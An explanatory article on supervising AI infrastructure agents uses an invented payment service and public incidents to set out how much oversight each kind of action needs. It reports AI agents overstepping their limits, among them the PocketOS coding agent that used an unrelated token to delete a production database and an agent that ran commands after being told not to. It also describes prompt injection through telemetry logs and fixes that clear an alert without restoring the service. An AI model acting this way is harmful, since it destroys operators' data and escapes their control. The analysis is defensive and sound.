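# Proactive AI operations: how human supervision of infrastructure agents can be withdrawn in steps

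## What infrastructure agents do and what acting unprompted means

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that watches running computer services, works out why they fail and, where its owner permits, changes them. Such agents are part of AIOps, which applies statistical or AI methods to operational data to detect, diagnose, fix or prevent faults in IT systems. Most AIOps tools are not agents. In their survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) call a system agentic when it meets at least two of four criteria: it has an explicit operational goal, it keeps a lasting record of its investigation and hypotheses, it repeatedly chooses what to look at or which tool to use, and it decides whether to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence. Companies already sell such agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its Ops Agent generally available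 in December 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

Infrastructure agents take on the work of on-call engineers, who take turns answering alarms day and night. Google and many other companies call them site reliability engineers, or SREs. These engineers are responsible for production, the live system that users depend on, as opposed to test or staging copies.

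### The payment service

Consider an invented online shop with an ordinary set-up. Its payment service runs on a container cluster. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. A cluster is a pool of machines whose control software (often Kubernetes) starts containers, moves them between machines and replaces those that fail. Many identical copies of the payment program, called servers here, run at more than one site and write to one main database, which has a standby copy.

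In a normal week the service has about 40 incidents of the sort that a restart clears. That is one every four hours or so, nights and weekends included. The shop has installed an agent with the technical means to do five things:

- restart a server;
- add capacity, by starting more servers;
- roll back a release, which puts the previous version of the software back into service;
- drain a site, which sends its traffic to the other sites;
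- fail over the database, which makes the standby copy the main one.

A mistaken restart interrupts one server among many. A mistaken failover can touch every order the shop takes.

### One incident from alert to review

Whether a slow checkout counts as an incident depends on a target the shop has set beforehand. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for how reliably a service must work, and the error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target and 3 million requests over four weeks. Its budget is 3,000 errors, so a single outage with 1,500 errors uses half of it. If the payment service had the same target and traffic, a complete outage at the average rate of traffic would use the whole budget in about 40 minutes. The budget would also run out after 160 small incidents in four weeks if each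 caused only 19 failed payments.

A target of 100% reliability would be a mistake. Users rarely notice the last fraction of reliability because, as Google's *Embracing Risk* points out, they reach the service through less reliable things such as the mobile network. Changes are also the leading cause of outages, so operators could never safely change a service that had no room for failure.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the shop ships a flawed release that keeps objects in a cache, a store of recently used data, and never removes them. As memory fills up, the program begins to stall while it tries to free some, and payment calls slow down. The checkout page retries the slow calls, and the extra traffic slows everything further until the service misses its SLO.

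**Detection** depends on telemetry, the data that a running system emits. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use or error rate; logs record individual events; traces follow one request through all the services it passes. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, in *Incident Management Guide*, recommend alerts on what customers experience and advise against alerts on the system's internals, which match user harm poorly. They make an exception for a service about to hit a hard quota, because it can go from no failures to total failure instantly. Detection often happens later than a dashboard suggests. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* counts an incident as starting when customers first feel the impact, even if the monitoring missed it.

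In **triage**, the agent groups related alerts, judges how serious the problem is and assigns it to an owner. In the shop, the same bad release may trigger alerts from payments, checkout and the order queue.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before looking for the cause. They might divert traffic or switch off subsystems, for instance. This is called mitigation, an action that stops harm to users whether or not it removes the cause. In practice, the stages therefore often happen out of order, with some mitigation coming before any diagnosis.

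**Diagnosis** works by forming hypotheses and testing them. Recent changes are a good place to start, and here they lead to the release. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on. It need not be the component with the strangest readings, which in this case might well be the checkout. Some tests only read data, but others change the system, so an agent that runs them on production is already acting on it. Such tests have side effects. Google gives the example of more detailed logging, which can make a slow service even slower and leave the engineer unsure what the result means.

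Two **mitigations** now look promising. A restart empties the memory and speeds up payments until the cache fills again, while a rollback removes the flaw. **Recovery** is complete only when the service is back within its SLO and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to production alerts, which waits for a set period after a mitigation and finishes if the alert has cleared. In the shop, a check like that would pass the restart whenever the wait was shorter than the time the cache takes to refill.

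The last step is the **review**, or postmortem, in which the team writes down what happened and what should change. Crume and colleagues insist that it be blameless because, they argue, blaming individuals teaches nobody anything. A good review leads to a lasting change, such as a new test or a better alert. The team can also use it to ask how many of the 40 weekly restarts are hiding a flaw like this one.

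### Scripts, models and agents

Engineers have long automated parts of this sequence, and authors divide the history differently. Malik (2026) counts five generations of automation in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, an account from Microsoft's cloud network operations. Zhao and colleagues count three and leave out scripts. For supervision, the useful division is into three groups: scripts and fixed rules, models that detect or rank, and agents that choose their own queries and tools.

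A script holds the steps of a procedure, and an engineer decides when to run it. A rule also specifies when to act, for example "restart a payment server if its memory use stays above 90% for five minutes." A rule is fast and predictable in the cases its author foresaw. In other cases it does nothing or does the wrong thing, and Malik notes that it often fails silently. Because a condition is either true or false, a rule can't represent a fault that only partly resembles a known one.

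AIOps models learn from data what normal behaviour looks like. They score how unusual a reading is, group alerts, or rank the services most likely to be at fault. Later models also use a map of service dependencies. These models can handle far more data than rules can, but each one follows the same fixed process from a predefined input to a predefined output for every incident. Somebody still has to connect the ranking to a cause and choose a response.

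The language-model agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. After an alert about slow payments, it might pull traces, see the stalls, check memory, and then list the day's releases. If the evidence runs out, it can stop and call a human. Zhao and colleagues define such agents by this choice of the next observation or action, rather than by fluent text. Choosing this way lets an agent attempt a case for which nobody has written a rule and no past incident provides a pattern.

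An agent's behaviour is less repeatable than a fixed rule's. A fixed rule takes the same action whenever it receives the same input, so a test it has passed remains good evidence as long as the rule and its surroundings have not changed. Zhao and colleagues model an agent's decision as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the evidence so far, the agent's current beliefs about the cause, its tools and its permissions. Two runs on the same incident can therefore take different routes and end in different actions.

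Measurements of this are few and old. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) built four prototype agents and gave them three tasks that involved creating virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, with eight trials of each task. The agent that typed commands succeeded every time, while the one that clicked through the web portal succeeded in a third of its trials. Errors increased when tasks took several steps. The models were from the GPT-4 era, so the success rates are out of date. The researchers also changed the wording of the prompt from trial to trial, so the results reflect both chance and sensitivity to phrasing. They ran eight trials because one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed, and that reason still holds.

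The older tools are still useful alongside agents. A specialised model that needs little compute is better suited to scoring millions of readings a minute, and an agent can call both scripts and such models as tools.

### Who starts an action and who approves it

Discussions of autonomy tend to conflate who starts an action with who approves it. In *Autonomous Automation*, a talk on server repair at the network company Cloudflare, Mariscal (2023) defines automation as performing tasks without much human intervention, and autonomy as also making decisions without any. These definitions don't specify whether the absent human would have started the work or approved it. Malik uses a single table column for authority, in which scripts are "human-triggered", rules "system-triggered" and AI advice "human-approved". The first two labels describe who starts an action, and the third describes who approves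 it.

What starts an action and how it is approved are better treated as separate questions. An action can start from a human request, an alert, a schedule (such as a nightly capacity check) or a forecast that something will soon fail. An unprompted action is a change the agent starts without a human request, as in the last three cases. People can approve an action by reviewing it individually or by writing a policy beforehand that covers all actions of its kind. Either form of approval can apply to an action no matter what started it, as the payment service shows.

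| | A person approves this action | A policy already permits it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person asks** | An engineer asks for a rollback of last night's release. The agent prepares it and waits for her to confirm. | An engineer asks the agent to get payments moving. It finds a stuck server and restarts it without coming back to her. |
| **An alert, schedule or forecast starts it (unprompted)** | An alert at 3 a.m. starts an investigation. The agent proposes a database failover and waits for the on-call engineer. | An alert at 3 a.m. starts an investigation. The agent restarts one server and leaves a note for the morning. |

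Calling an agent "autonomous" tends to obscure the case in the lower left cell, where the agent starts, investigates and chooses an action by itself but can't carry it out until somebody agrees. Google's AI Operator belongs in both lower cells. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that alerts trigger it, that a human must accept its proposals for critical operations, and that it handles minor incidents alone. Google grades these arrangements as levels of autonomy.

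Systems that start without a request and act without approval, as in the lower right cell, are older than language models. The memory rule above restarts the server this way, and few people would find that alarming. The person who wrote the rule chose the action in advance and could list every case in which it would happen. With an agent in the same cell, people have approved a kind of action, but the agent chooses when to take it and on what target.

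In the upper right cell, a request for an outcome ("get payments moving") does not approve any particular way of reaching it, and the engineer who made the request may be surprised by the method the agent chooses. An engineer who asks for a rollback already has a reason for it, but when the agent starts unprompted and wakes someone at 3 a.m., that person may have little to judge by except the agent's own account.

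None of this depends on how capable the agent is, so Zhao and colleagues distinguish capability from authority. A system can be very good at diagnosis but have read-only permission, while a simple controller with no general diagnostic ability can be authorized to perform one recovery action. In their scheme, more evidence can make the agent more confident in its diagnosis, but only a new human decision can expand the set of actions it may take.

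### Why operators want less supervision

The usual argument for letting agents act unprompted is the volume of work. Malik describes a network of over 12 million devices with about 3,000 incidents a day, where common kinds of incident took 10.2 hours on average to resolve before the changes he reports. These are one author's figures about his own employer. A vendor's claim in Stevens (2026), *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, is weaker evidence still. The president of NeuBird AI, which sells an incident-response agent, says that some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up, while the teams handling them stayed the same size or shrank. The payment service is far smaller, but its 40 restarts a week would still take an engineer ten hours at 15 minutes each, much of it at night.

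Speed matters as well as volume. If the on-call engineer needs ten minutes to wake up, read the proposal and approve it, a complete outage uses up a quarter of the shop's four-week error budget in that time. When a fault makes itself worse, as the retries at checkout do, the delay also makes the repair harder.

The newer argument concerns AI-written code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that organisations are aiming for up to four times the development output, that human review cannot grow at that rate, and that Google wants to hold the cost of operations steady during this growth. DQ Channels' *Agent-to-Agent integration between New Relic and AWS DevOps agent accelerates incident resolution* cites a 2026 New Relic report in which 94% of leaders rated AI-generated code as higher quality during review, but 78% reported more incidents after deployment. These figures deserve caution because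 New Relic sells monitoring software and the figures come from leaders' reports rather than incident counts.

Faster releases also make rollback, a common remedy for faults, less useful. When dozens of changes have gone in since the last good version, rolling back may remove security patches and other people's fixes along with the fault.

### Why production differs from a test environment

A wrong action in a test copy of the shop wastes an afternoon, but in production it affects customers at once. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's speed and scale can spread a failure further and faster than a human operator would. The danger of an action also depends on conditions that a test copy may not reproduce. Their example is draining a cell, which takes one group of machines out of the traffic rotation. The same command may carry little risk on a normal day and a great deal during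 a regional peak, when the remaining machines have no room for the extra load.

No one can rewind production and try again, either. Each action changes the system and the evidence left for the next decision, so a restart that restores payments may also erase the memory contents that would have exposed the faulty cache. Some actions cannot really be undone. If the standby database was a few seconds behind when the agent failed over to it, the shop may have charged customers for orders it no longer has on record, and switching back does not by itself restore those orders.

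## How agents and automation have damaged production systems

Detailed public accounts of AI agents damaging production are rare. Two of the best documented incidents, from December 2025 and April 2026, involve coding agents, which write and change software for developers, rather than agents built to run services. One reason may be that few infrastructure agents can change anything yet. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 operations systems built on language models and found only two with the authority to change a service. The coding agents reached production through credentials meant for people or for other jobs. Infrastructure agents have access to production from the start, so the coding agents' failures are directly relevant to them. Conventional automation caused the AWS outage of October 2025, which did far more damage than either coding-agent incident. Comparing the three helps to separate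 the risks of AI agents from the risks of any fast automation.

### Kiro and the AWS cost tool, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused an AWS outage the previous December. According to The Stack, the newspaper's sources were four Amazon employees. The Standard's summary of the report says that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that the interruption to a customer-facing system lasted 13 hours. According to the employees, as reported in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

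Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* places the region in China. AWS also told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, though The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.

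The two accounts mostly answer different questions, so they can both be right. The employees describe the action the agent took, and Amazon explains why nothing stopped it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That is true of the permission, since anyone using a broad role can delete an environment, but it does not explain why this tool deleted one. The employees' account does not explain why Kiro, which asks for approval by default, went ahead. Either somebody had configured it to act without asking, or somebody approved the deletion. The lesson is about which actions may run without approval in the first case, and about the quality of the approval in the second.

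The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim of a second "entirely false". Amazon's statement describes the first interruption as brief without giving its duration, and it does not explain what problem Kiro encountered or how engineers restored the service. A fuller account may never appear, because AWS commits to public post-event summaries only for issues with broad and significant customer impact.

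### PocketOS, April 2026

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes an incident at his company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run their business. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch (a login that did not match what the system expected). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a service's data, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.

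To do that, the agent needed a token, a stored key that lets a program give commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's interface also accepted it for deletions. The agent sent a single delete command, which erased the production database and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds.

This happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Some reports give the 25th, but Crane calls 23 April the day before the incident, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the 24th. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

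Railway had recovered the data by Monday 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account of Railway's side, confirms that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The delete command had also removed the backups from the customer's screen, so they only looked lost. Much of the harm that weekend came from PocketOS not knowing that a good copy existed. Crane says that after more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

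Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the command and on where the token came from, but disagree about the permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, although he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that this token had the widest access possible. The tokens he describes partly support Crane's complaint, because they can be limited to a workspace, project or environment but not to particular operations. A token confined to staging would have prevented the loss, but none of these limits could have produced a token that allowed only domain changes in production.

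Abdelwahab also reports that deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same deletions made through the API, which programs use, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain itself produces an explanation that fits the conversation, whether or not it matches what drove the earlier choice. The answer does confirm that the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that nobody had requested, but Railway's servers had no way of enforcing it.

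### The AWS outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. Because machines come and go constantly, AWS automated the upkeep of these addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines to use, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently of one another. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how they failed on the night of 19 October:

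1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and it was. Unusual delays then held it up while it applied the plan.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied the newest one everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote DynamoDB's main regional entry with its old plan.
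5. The clean-up deleted that plan because of its age, although it was now the plan in force.

The deletion left the entry empty, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB in that region. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair the damage. AWS had deliberately given both programs the authority they used. An Enactor could replace a live entry, and the clean-up could delete old plans, even one still in use.

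Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but the event went on for almost twelve hours more. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server, and many leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but so many needed renewal that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, making it longer. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers proceeded cautiously, limiting the incoming work and restarting selected machines.

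AWS is the only source for the internal sequence, but outside measurements are consistent with it. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), from the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, also traces the outage to a DNS race condition, a fault that depends on the order of events. It reports over 15 hours of disruption and names Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, which was possible only because people could still maintain the addresses without them. An operator who gives routine work to an agent also needs to keep the ability to do that work without it.

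### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email and office services failed for more than 24 hours from 12 November 2026, and the next day the US aviation regulator halted departures nationwide. These failures were part of a series of large outages that month that led many people to suspect AI agents. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that Microsoft, in a preliminary report, traced its failure to a software defect and ruled out AI agents, and that the regulator found telecommunications faults and no evidence of AI.

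AI did contribute indirectly to other failures that week, at the US National Security Agency and at several large banks. Forlini (2026) explains in *'A failure of implementation'* that AI models now find security flaws so quickly that companies rush out patches, and that some patches broke the systems they were meant to protect. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff to this work and hired 1,000 contractors. The link between the patches and the outages comes from a US senator's office and a press report about testimony to Congress, which are weaker evidence than detailed technical accounts would be. If the link is real, people made the changes that caused the outages, under pressure to install more patches than they could test properly. That pressure is also a reason to hand such changes to agents, but the agents' changes would be just as hard to test.

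Agents have continued to cause direct damage on a smaller scale. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season.

### Wrong diagnoses and excessive reach

A **wrong diagnosis** does harm once an agent acts on it. Faults in connected services often show up far from their cause, and Zhao and colleagues warn that well-monitored components can look more suspicious simply because they produce more evidence. They cite two benchmarks that measure diagnostic errors. On OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 cases with deliberately injected faults, agents named the correct service in 76.0% of cases, but gave a verified path from cause to symptom in only 61.5% and found the complete set of root causes in 20.7%. On ORCA-bench, a set of on-call tasks, agents invented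 causes in up to 40% of cases.

Injected faults differ from natural ones, so these rates would not apply exactly to the payment service from the previous section. The gap between the rates still matters there, because an agent that correctly traces a fault to the payment service but misses the faulty release will restart servers when it should roll back the release.

A diagnosis can also go out of date. The delayed Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. An agent takes a similar risk when it follows a procedure written before the architecture changed, or when it retrieves its own mistaken conclusion from an earlier incident and treats it as evidence. The early signs are claims that cite no telemetry or contradict it, answers that change from one attempt to the next, and procedures whose version or date does not match the running system.

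**Action beyond the task** begins when an agent meets an obstacle. The PocketOS agent was working in staging when it hit a login problem, and it treated removing the problem as part of its job. Abdelwahab argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that after a mistake it tends to carry on where a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the sequence of events fits his description. Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

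The main warning sign is an agent trying to access a target, tool or credential that its task does not require. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a token before it deleted the data, so the warning sign appeared while the data was still intact.

**Inherited permissions** allow such a choice to cause damage. In both agent cases, the agent used access that somebody had set up for another purpose. Engineers often hold permissions that do little harm because they never use them, but an agent looking for a way around an obstacle may well try them. If the shop's agent runs under the on-call engineer's role, it may be able to delete the database as well as restart a payment server.

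The operator can see this sign before any incident by comparing what a role or token allows with what its holder has done over the past few months. A large difference means that the agent has more authority than anyone decided to give it. The operator therefore has to grant autonomy for a particular action on a particular target, because approving "the agent" would cover everything its credentials allow.

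### Feedback loops and shared mistakes

**Feedback loops between controllers** occur when one automatic response creates the condition that triggers the next. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, used health checks to remove faulty machines. New machines had entered service before their network settings reached them, so some checks failed although the machines and the services behind them were healthy. The system removed these machines, then restored them when the next check passed. The repeated switching overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more working capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the healthy machines returned to service.

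Microsoft's outage in November 2026 followed a similar pattern. Its network gateways were already missing about 14% of their capacity when a routine failover sent extra traffic through them. As servers stopped responding, the system redirected their traffic to the remaining servers. At the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

An infrastructure agent adds another controller to such a system. Suppose the shop's agent drains a site because the site's error rate is rising. The traffic moves to the other sites and their error rates rise too, which seems to justify draining another one. Each decision looks reasonable if the agent considers only one site at a time. Warning signs include components that flip between healthy and unhealthy, the same action repeated on the same target, and load that rises elsewhere after each intervention.

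Adding agents to check the first one helps only if they can be wrong independently. **Several agents may share one false assumption** because they run on the same model, read the same telemetry or receive the same summary of the incident. Zhao and colleagues reviewed a system in which specialised agents vote on the cause, and concluded that consensus reduces correlated errors but does not remove them. They treat agreement without independent evidence as a warning sign. Three agents that all accept a wrong map of the shop's services will agree on the wrong server, and their unanimous answer will look more convincing than a single agent's guess.

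Conventional software has the same weakness. AWS ran its three Enactors independently in separate zones so that one could fail without stopping the others. This protected against the loss of a zone but not against a flaw in their shared design. Once the active plan had disappeared, all three were stuck.

### Manipulated telemetry

Outsiders write part of a system's telemetry. A visitor to an online shop supplies the text of each request and the name of the browser, and an accurate log preserves both. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating intrusions, concludes that a log becomes an untrusted input once a language model reads it. Unlike a fixed rule that only counts errors, a language model reads the text and may follow **instructions planted in telemetry** as though they came from its operator. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker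 never addresses the agent directly.

*LogJack* (2026), a study of planted instructions in cloud logs, notes that the attacker needs no permissions in the victim's cloud account, only some influence over the error messages that the application records. An attacker who could not restart or delete anything in the shop directly might therefore do so through an agent that has those permissions.

Planted text can cause harm without containing an order, because false readings can lead an agent that is correctly following its instructions to apply a harmful remedy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which misleading telemetry led operations agents to compromise their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked those attacks without hurting normal performance. The research shows that the attack can work, but gives little indication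 of how often anyone tries it on live services. In the nearest real incident cited in *LogJack*, attackers instead slipped a prompt into an extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, telling the AI to delete stored data, virtual machines and user accounts.

Planted instructions are fairly easy to spot because they appear in a log as text that asks for secrets or tells the reader to run a command. False readings are harder to spot. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests checking whether the number of events sent matches the number received, and whether a single source accounts for most of the bad results, such as one customer accounting for 90% of a tool's reported failures. It also recommends auditing changes to the definition of success. An attacker who can make "page not found" count as a good response does not need to falsify any readings.

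A further check compares different kinds of telemetry. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, proposes summarising metrics, traces and logs separately and calculating a score *d* for how far the three summaries disagree. They count as consistent if *d* ≤ *δ*, a threshold that the operator fixes using clean data before any test against attacks. If the shop's logs suddenly record thousands of failed payments while traces show payments completing normally, the score should rise. The survey notes that passing the check does not establish the truth, because sensors that share a weakness can agree and still be wrong, and that telemetry can mislead even without an attacker if it covers only part of the system.

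### A better signal without a working service

The simplest way for an agent to tell that it has finished is to check that the alert has cleared or the command has succeeded. An agent can pass either check by **improving the measured signal without restoring the service**. The restart that empties the payment service's memory is one example. A larger one occurred during the October 2025 AWS outage. In the early morning, customers could start new virtual machines again, so a monitor that counted successful launches would have shown a recovery. However, many of the new machines could not reach the network because the system that sends out network settings was hours behind. It returned to normal speed only at 10:36, about five hours after launches had begun to succeed.

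AWS's support centre failed in a related way. It had moved to another region as planned, and its designers had prepared for a system holding account data to give no usable response. Instead, that system returned invalid answers, which caused the centre to lock out legitimate customers and would have passed a check that tested only whether the system replied.

The clearest warning is a gap between an internal signal and what customers experience, as when launches succeed but connections fail, or memory use falls while orders are still stuck in the queue. Another warning is an alert that keeps coming back after the same fix. To notice either one, somebody has to keep measuring after the agent has closed the incident.

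## Deciding which actions an agent may take and under what supervision

Kiro and the PocketOS agent both did damage with access that somebody had set up for another purpose. The first design task for an infrastructure agent is therefore to list every action it could take on production. The operator can then decide which to allow and how closely people will supervise each one.

### Listing the actions

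The list should start from the agent's credentials and tools, because these determine what it can do. The shop installed its agent to do five things, but the on-call engineer's role would also let it delete a storage volume, so deletion belongs on the list. It should also include diagnostic steps that change the system, such as turning on more detailed logging, and actions outside the infrastructure, such as emailing customers about an outage.

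Permissions alone are too coarse for deciding which actions an agent may take and under what supervision. The first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of permissions for Amazon's DevOps Agent, listed ten operations. One of them, UpdateService, changes a service that runs in containers. With that permission alone, an agent could add servers to a payment service, restore its previous release or set its number of servers to zero.

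The shop would want to supervise these three changes very differently, so it needs a finer unit, the action class, which is one kind of action on one kind of target under stated conditions. For example, "restart one payment server that stores no data of its own, while at least 90% of the others at its site are healthy" is precise enough to approve or refuse, whereas "restart a payment server" is too vague.

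### Sorting by possible harm

Six properties of an action affect how much supervision it needs: reversibility, blast radius, time until harm, how quickly an error shows, dependence on current conditions, and frequency.

Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the operator can restore the earlier state. An action may not be fully reversible even if an opposite command exists. Traffic can return to a drained site within minutes, but customers whose payments failed in the meantime may have shopped elsewhere. Reversibility can also depend on how the action is issued. At Railway, users could undo a deletion only if they had made it in the dashboard, where deletions were delayed. Railway made API deletions safer by delaying them too, which is often better than supervising a dangerous action. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) goes further and requires every action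 that agents take on Microsoft's cloud network to be reversible.

Blast radius is the number of users, services or machines that an action can harm if it is wrong. Malik's system estimates it before each repair by checking which services and customers depend on the device being repaired, whether the network has enough spare equipment to do without it for a while, and whether other work in progress would make the loss worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the action and calls a person. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the system's map of dependencies.

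Time until harm is how long a fault can go untreated before users suffer badly. When this time is short, waiting for approval does more damage, but a wrong action is no less harmful. If the payment database is failing, every minute of waiting uses up error budget, but a mistaken failover may still lose orders. The shop could let the agent take a smaller step that delays the harm, such as switching off retries at checkout, and leave the failover to a person.

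Supervision after the event can help only if errors show up quickly enough. A bad restart raises one server's error rate within minutes. But orders lost in a failover may go unnoticed until customers complain days later, so an engineer who reviews the failover the next morning could easily find nothing wrong.

The risk of some actions also depends heavily on current conditions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google assesses the risk of every proposed action against the releases in progress, the state of the error budget, other open incidents and the time of day.

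The frequency of an action determines how much the operator gains from removing approval and how fast experience accumulates, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the action is. The shop's 40 restarts a week take ten hours of an engineer's time. If the shop fails over the database twice a year and each approval takes half an hour, removing approval would save one hour a year. After five years, the shop would have only ten cases to judge the agent by.

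Reversibility and blast radius should be judged together, because an irreversible action can be harmless, such as deleting one server's temporary files. When a loss would be both permanent and large, neither urgency nor frequency should outweigh it. These properties should therefore not be added into a single score, since a high value for frequency could offset a permanent loss.

### The payment service's actions

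Supervision comes in four steps. At the advice step, the agent suggests and a person acts. At the approval step, the agent acts after a person agrees. At the unattended step, it performs bounded actions without asking, and at the self-directed step it plans and carries out whole sequences of actions. The table gives the highest step that each of the shop's action classes could reach, though all of them would start lower. The frequencies are assumptions, except for the 40 restarts.

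| Action class | Can the shop undo it? | Who suffers if it is wrong? | When does an error show? | How often? | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server while the others are healthy | Mostly; the evidence in its memory is gone | Customers with a payment in progress on that server | Within minutes | 40 a week | Unattended |
| Add up to five servers | Yes, by removing them | Mainly the budget; the database too if it runs short of connections | Minutes to hours | 3 a week | Unattended, up to a fixed total |
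| Roll back the latest release | Usually, by releasing it again | All customers, if security patches or other fixes disappear | Minutes for a crash, weeks for a lost patch | 2 a month | Approval |
| Drain a site when traffic is low | Yes, within minutes | Few customers, because the other sites have room | Within minutes | 1 a month, at any load | Unattended |
| Drain a site near peak traffic | The traffic, but not the failed payments | Potentially every customer | Within seconds | Included above | Approval |
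| Fail over the database | Not fully; recent orders may be missing | Every customer | Possibly days later | 2 a year | Approval |
| Delete a storage volume | Only while a backup exists | Everyone whose data is on it | At once, or when someone next needs the data | Almost never | Advice |

The entry for rollbacks could change if the shop defined the class more narrowly. Suppose it covered only cases where the release went out less than 30 minutes ago, nothing else has shipped since, and the release made no change to the database. A rollback would then remove only that release, so the unattended step would be reasonable. Adding conditions like these is often an easier way to reduce supervision than improving the agent.

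Deletion stays at the advice step because letting the agent delete volumes would not help much. The shop almost never needs to delete one in a hurry, and a person who does it with her own credentials loses only a few minutes.

Malik's system sorts actions into just four categories, which are read-only actions, low-risk changes, high-risk changes and destructive actions. Four labels are easier to maintain than a table like this one, but a fixed label cannot describe an action whose risk changes during the day.

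### Draining a site at night and at peak

Suppose that the shop has three sites and that each can carry 40% of the traffic of the busiest hour. Together they have 20% more capacity than they need at peak. Suppose also that the shop never wants to plan on using more than 70% of its capacity, so as to leave room for retries and sudden demand. A drain is then safe to run unattended if

*L* ≤ 0.7 × *R*

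where *L* is the current traffic and *R* is the capacity of the sites that would remain, both as a percentage of peak traffic. With two sites remaining, *R* is 80 and the limit is 56. At night, when traffic is perhaps 20, the agent can drain a site and leave plenty of room. At peak, when traffic is 100, the two remaining sites could serve at most 80% of payments, and the retries from the failed fifth would add to the load.

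The limit also depends on the state of the system. If one site is already out of service for maintenance, draining another leaves *R* at 40 and the limit at 28. An evening drain with traffic at 45, which would normally pass, would then fail. The agent therefore has to check the limit at the moment it acts, or it may repeat the mistake of the delayed Enactor at AWS.

A drain that fails the check should move from the unattended step to the approval step rather than be ruled out. If one site is returning errors for every payment at peak, leaving it in service means that a third of all payments fail. Draining it reduces that to a fifth if the other two sites reject the excess cleanly, but if they collapse under the extra load, all payments fail. Someone who knows how the sites behave under overload therefore has to make the choice.

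The shop most needs unattended drains at night, when its engineers are asleep, and the drains that require approval happen to come mostly when people are awake.

### Google's five levels

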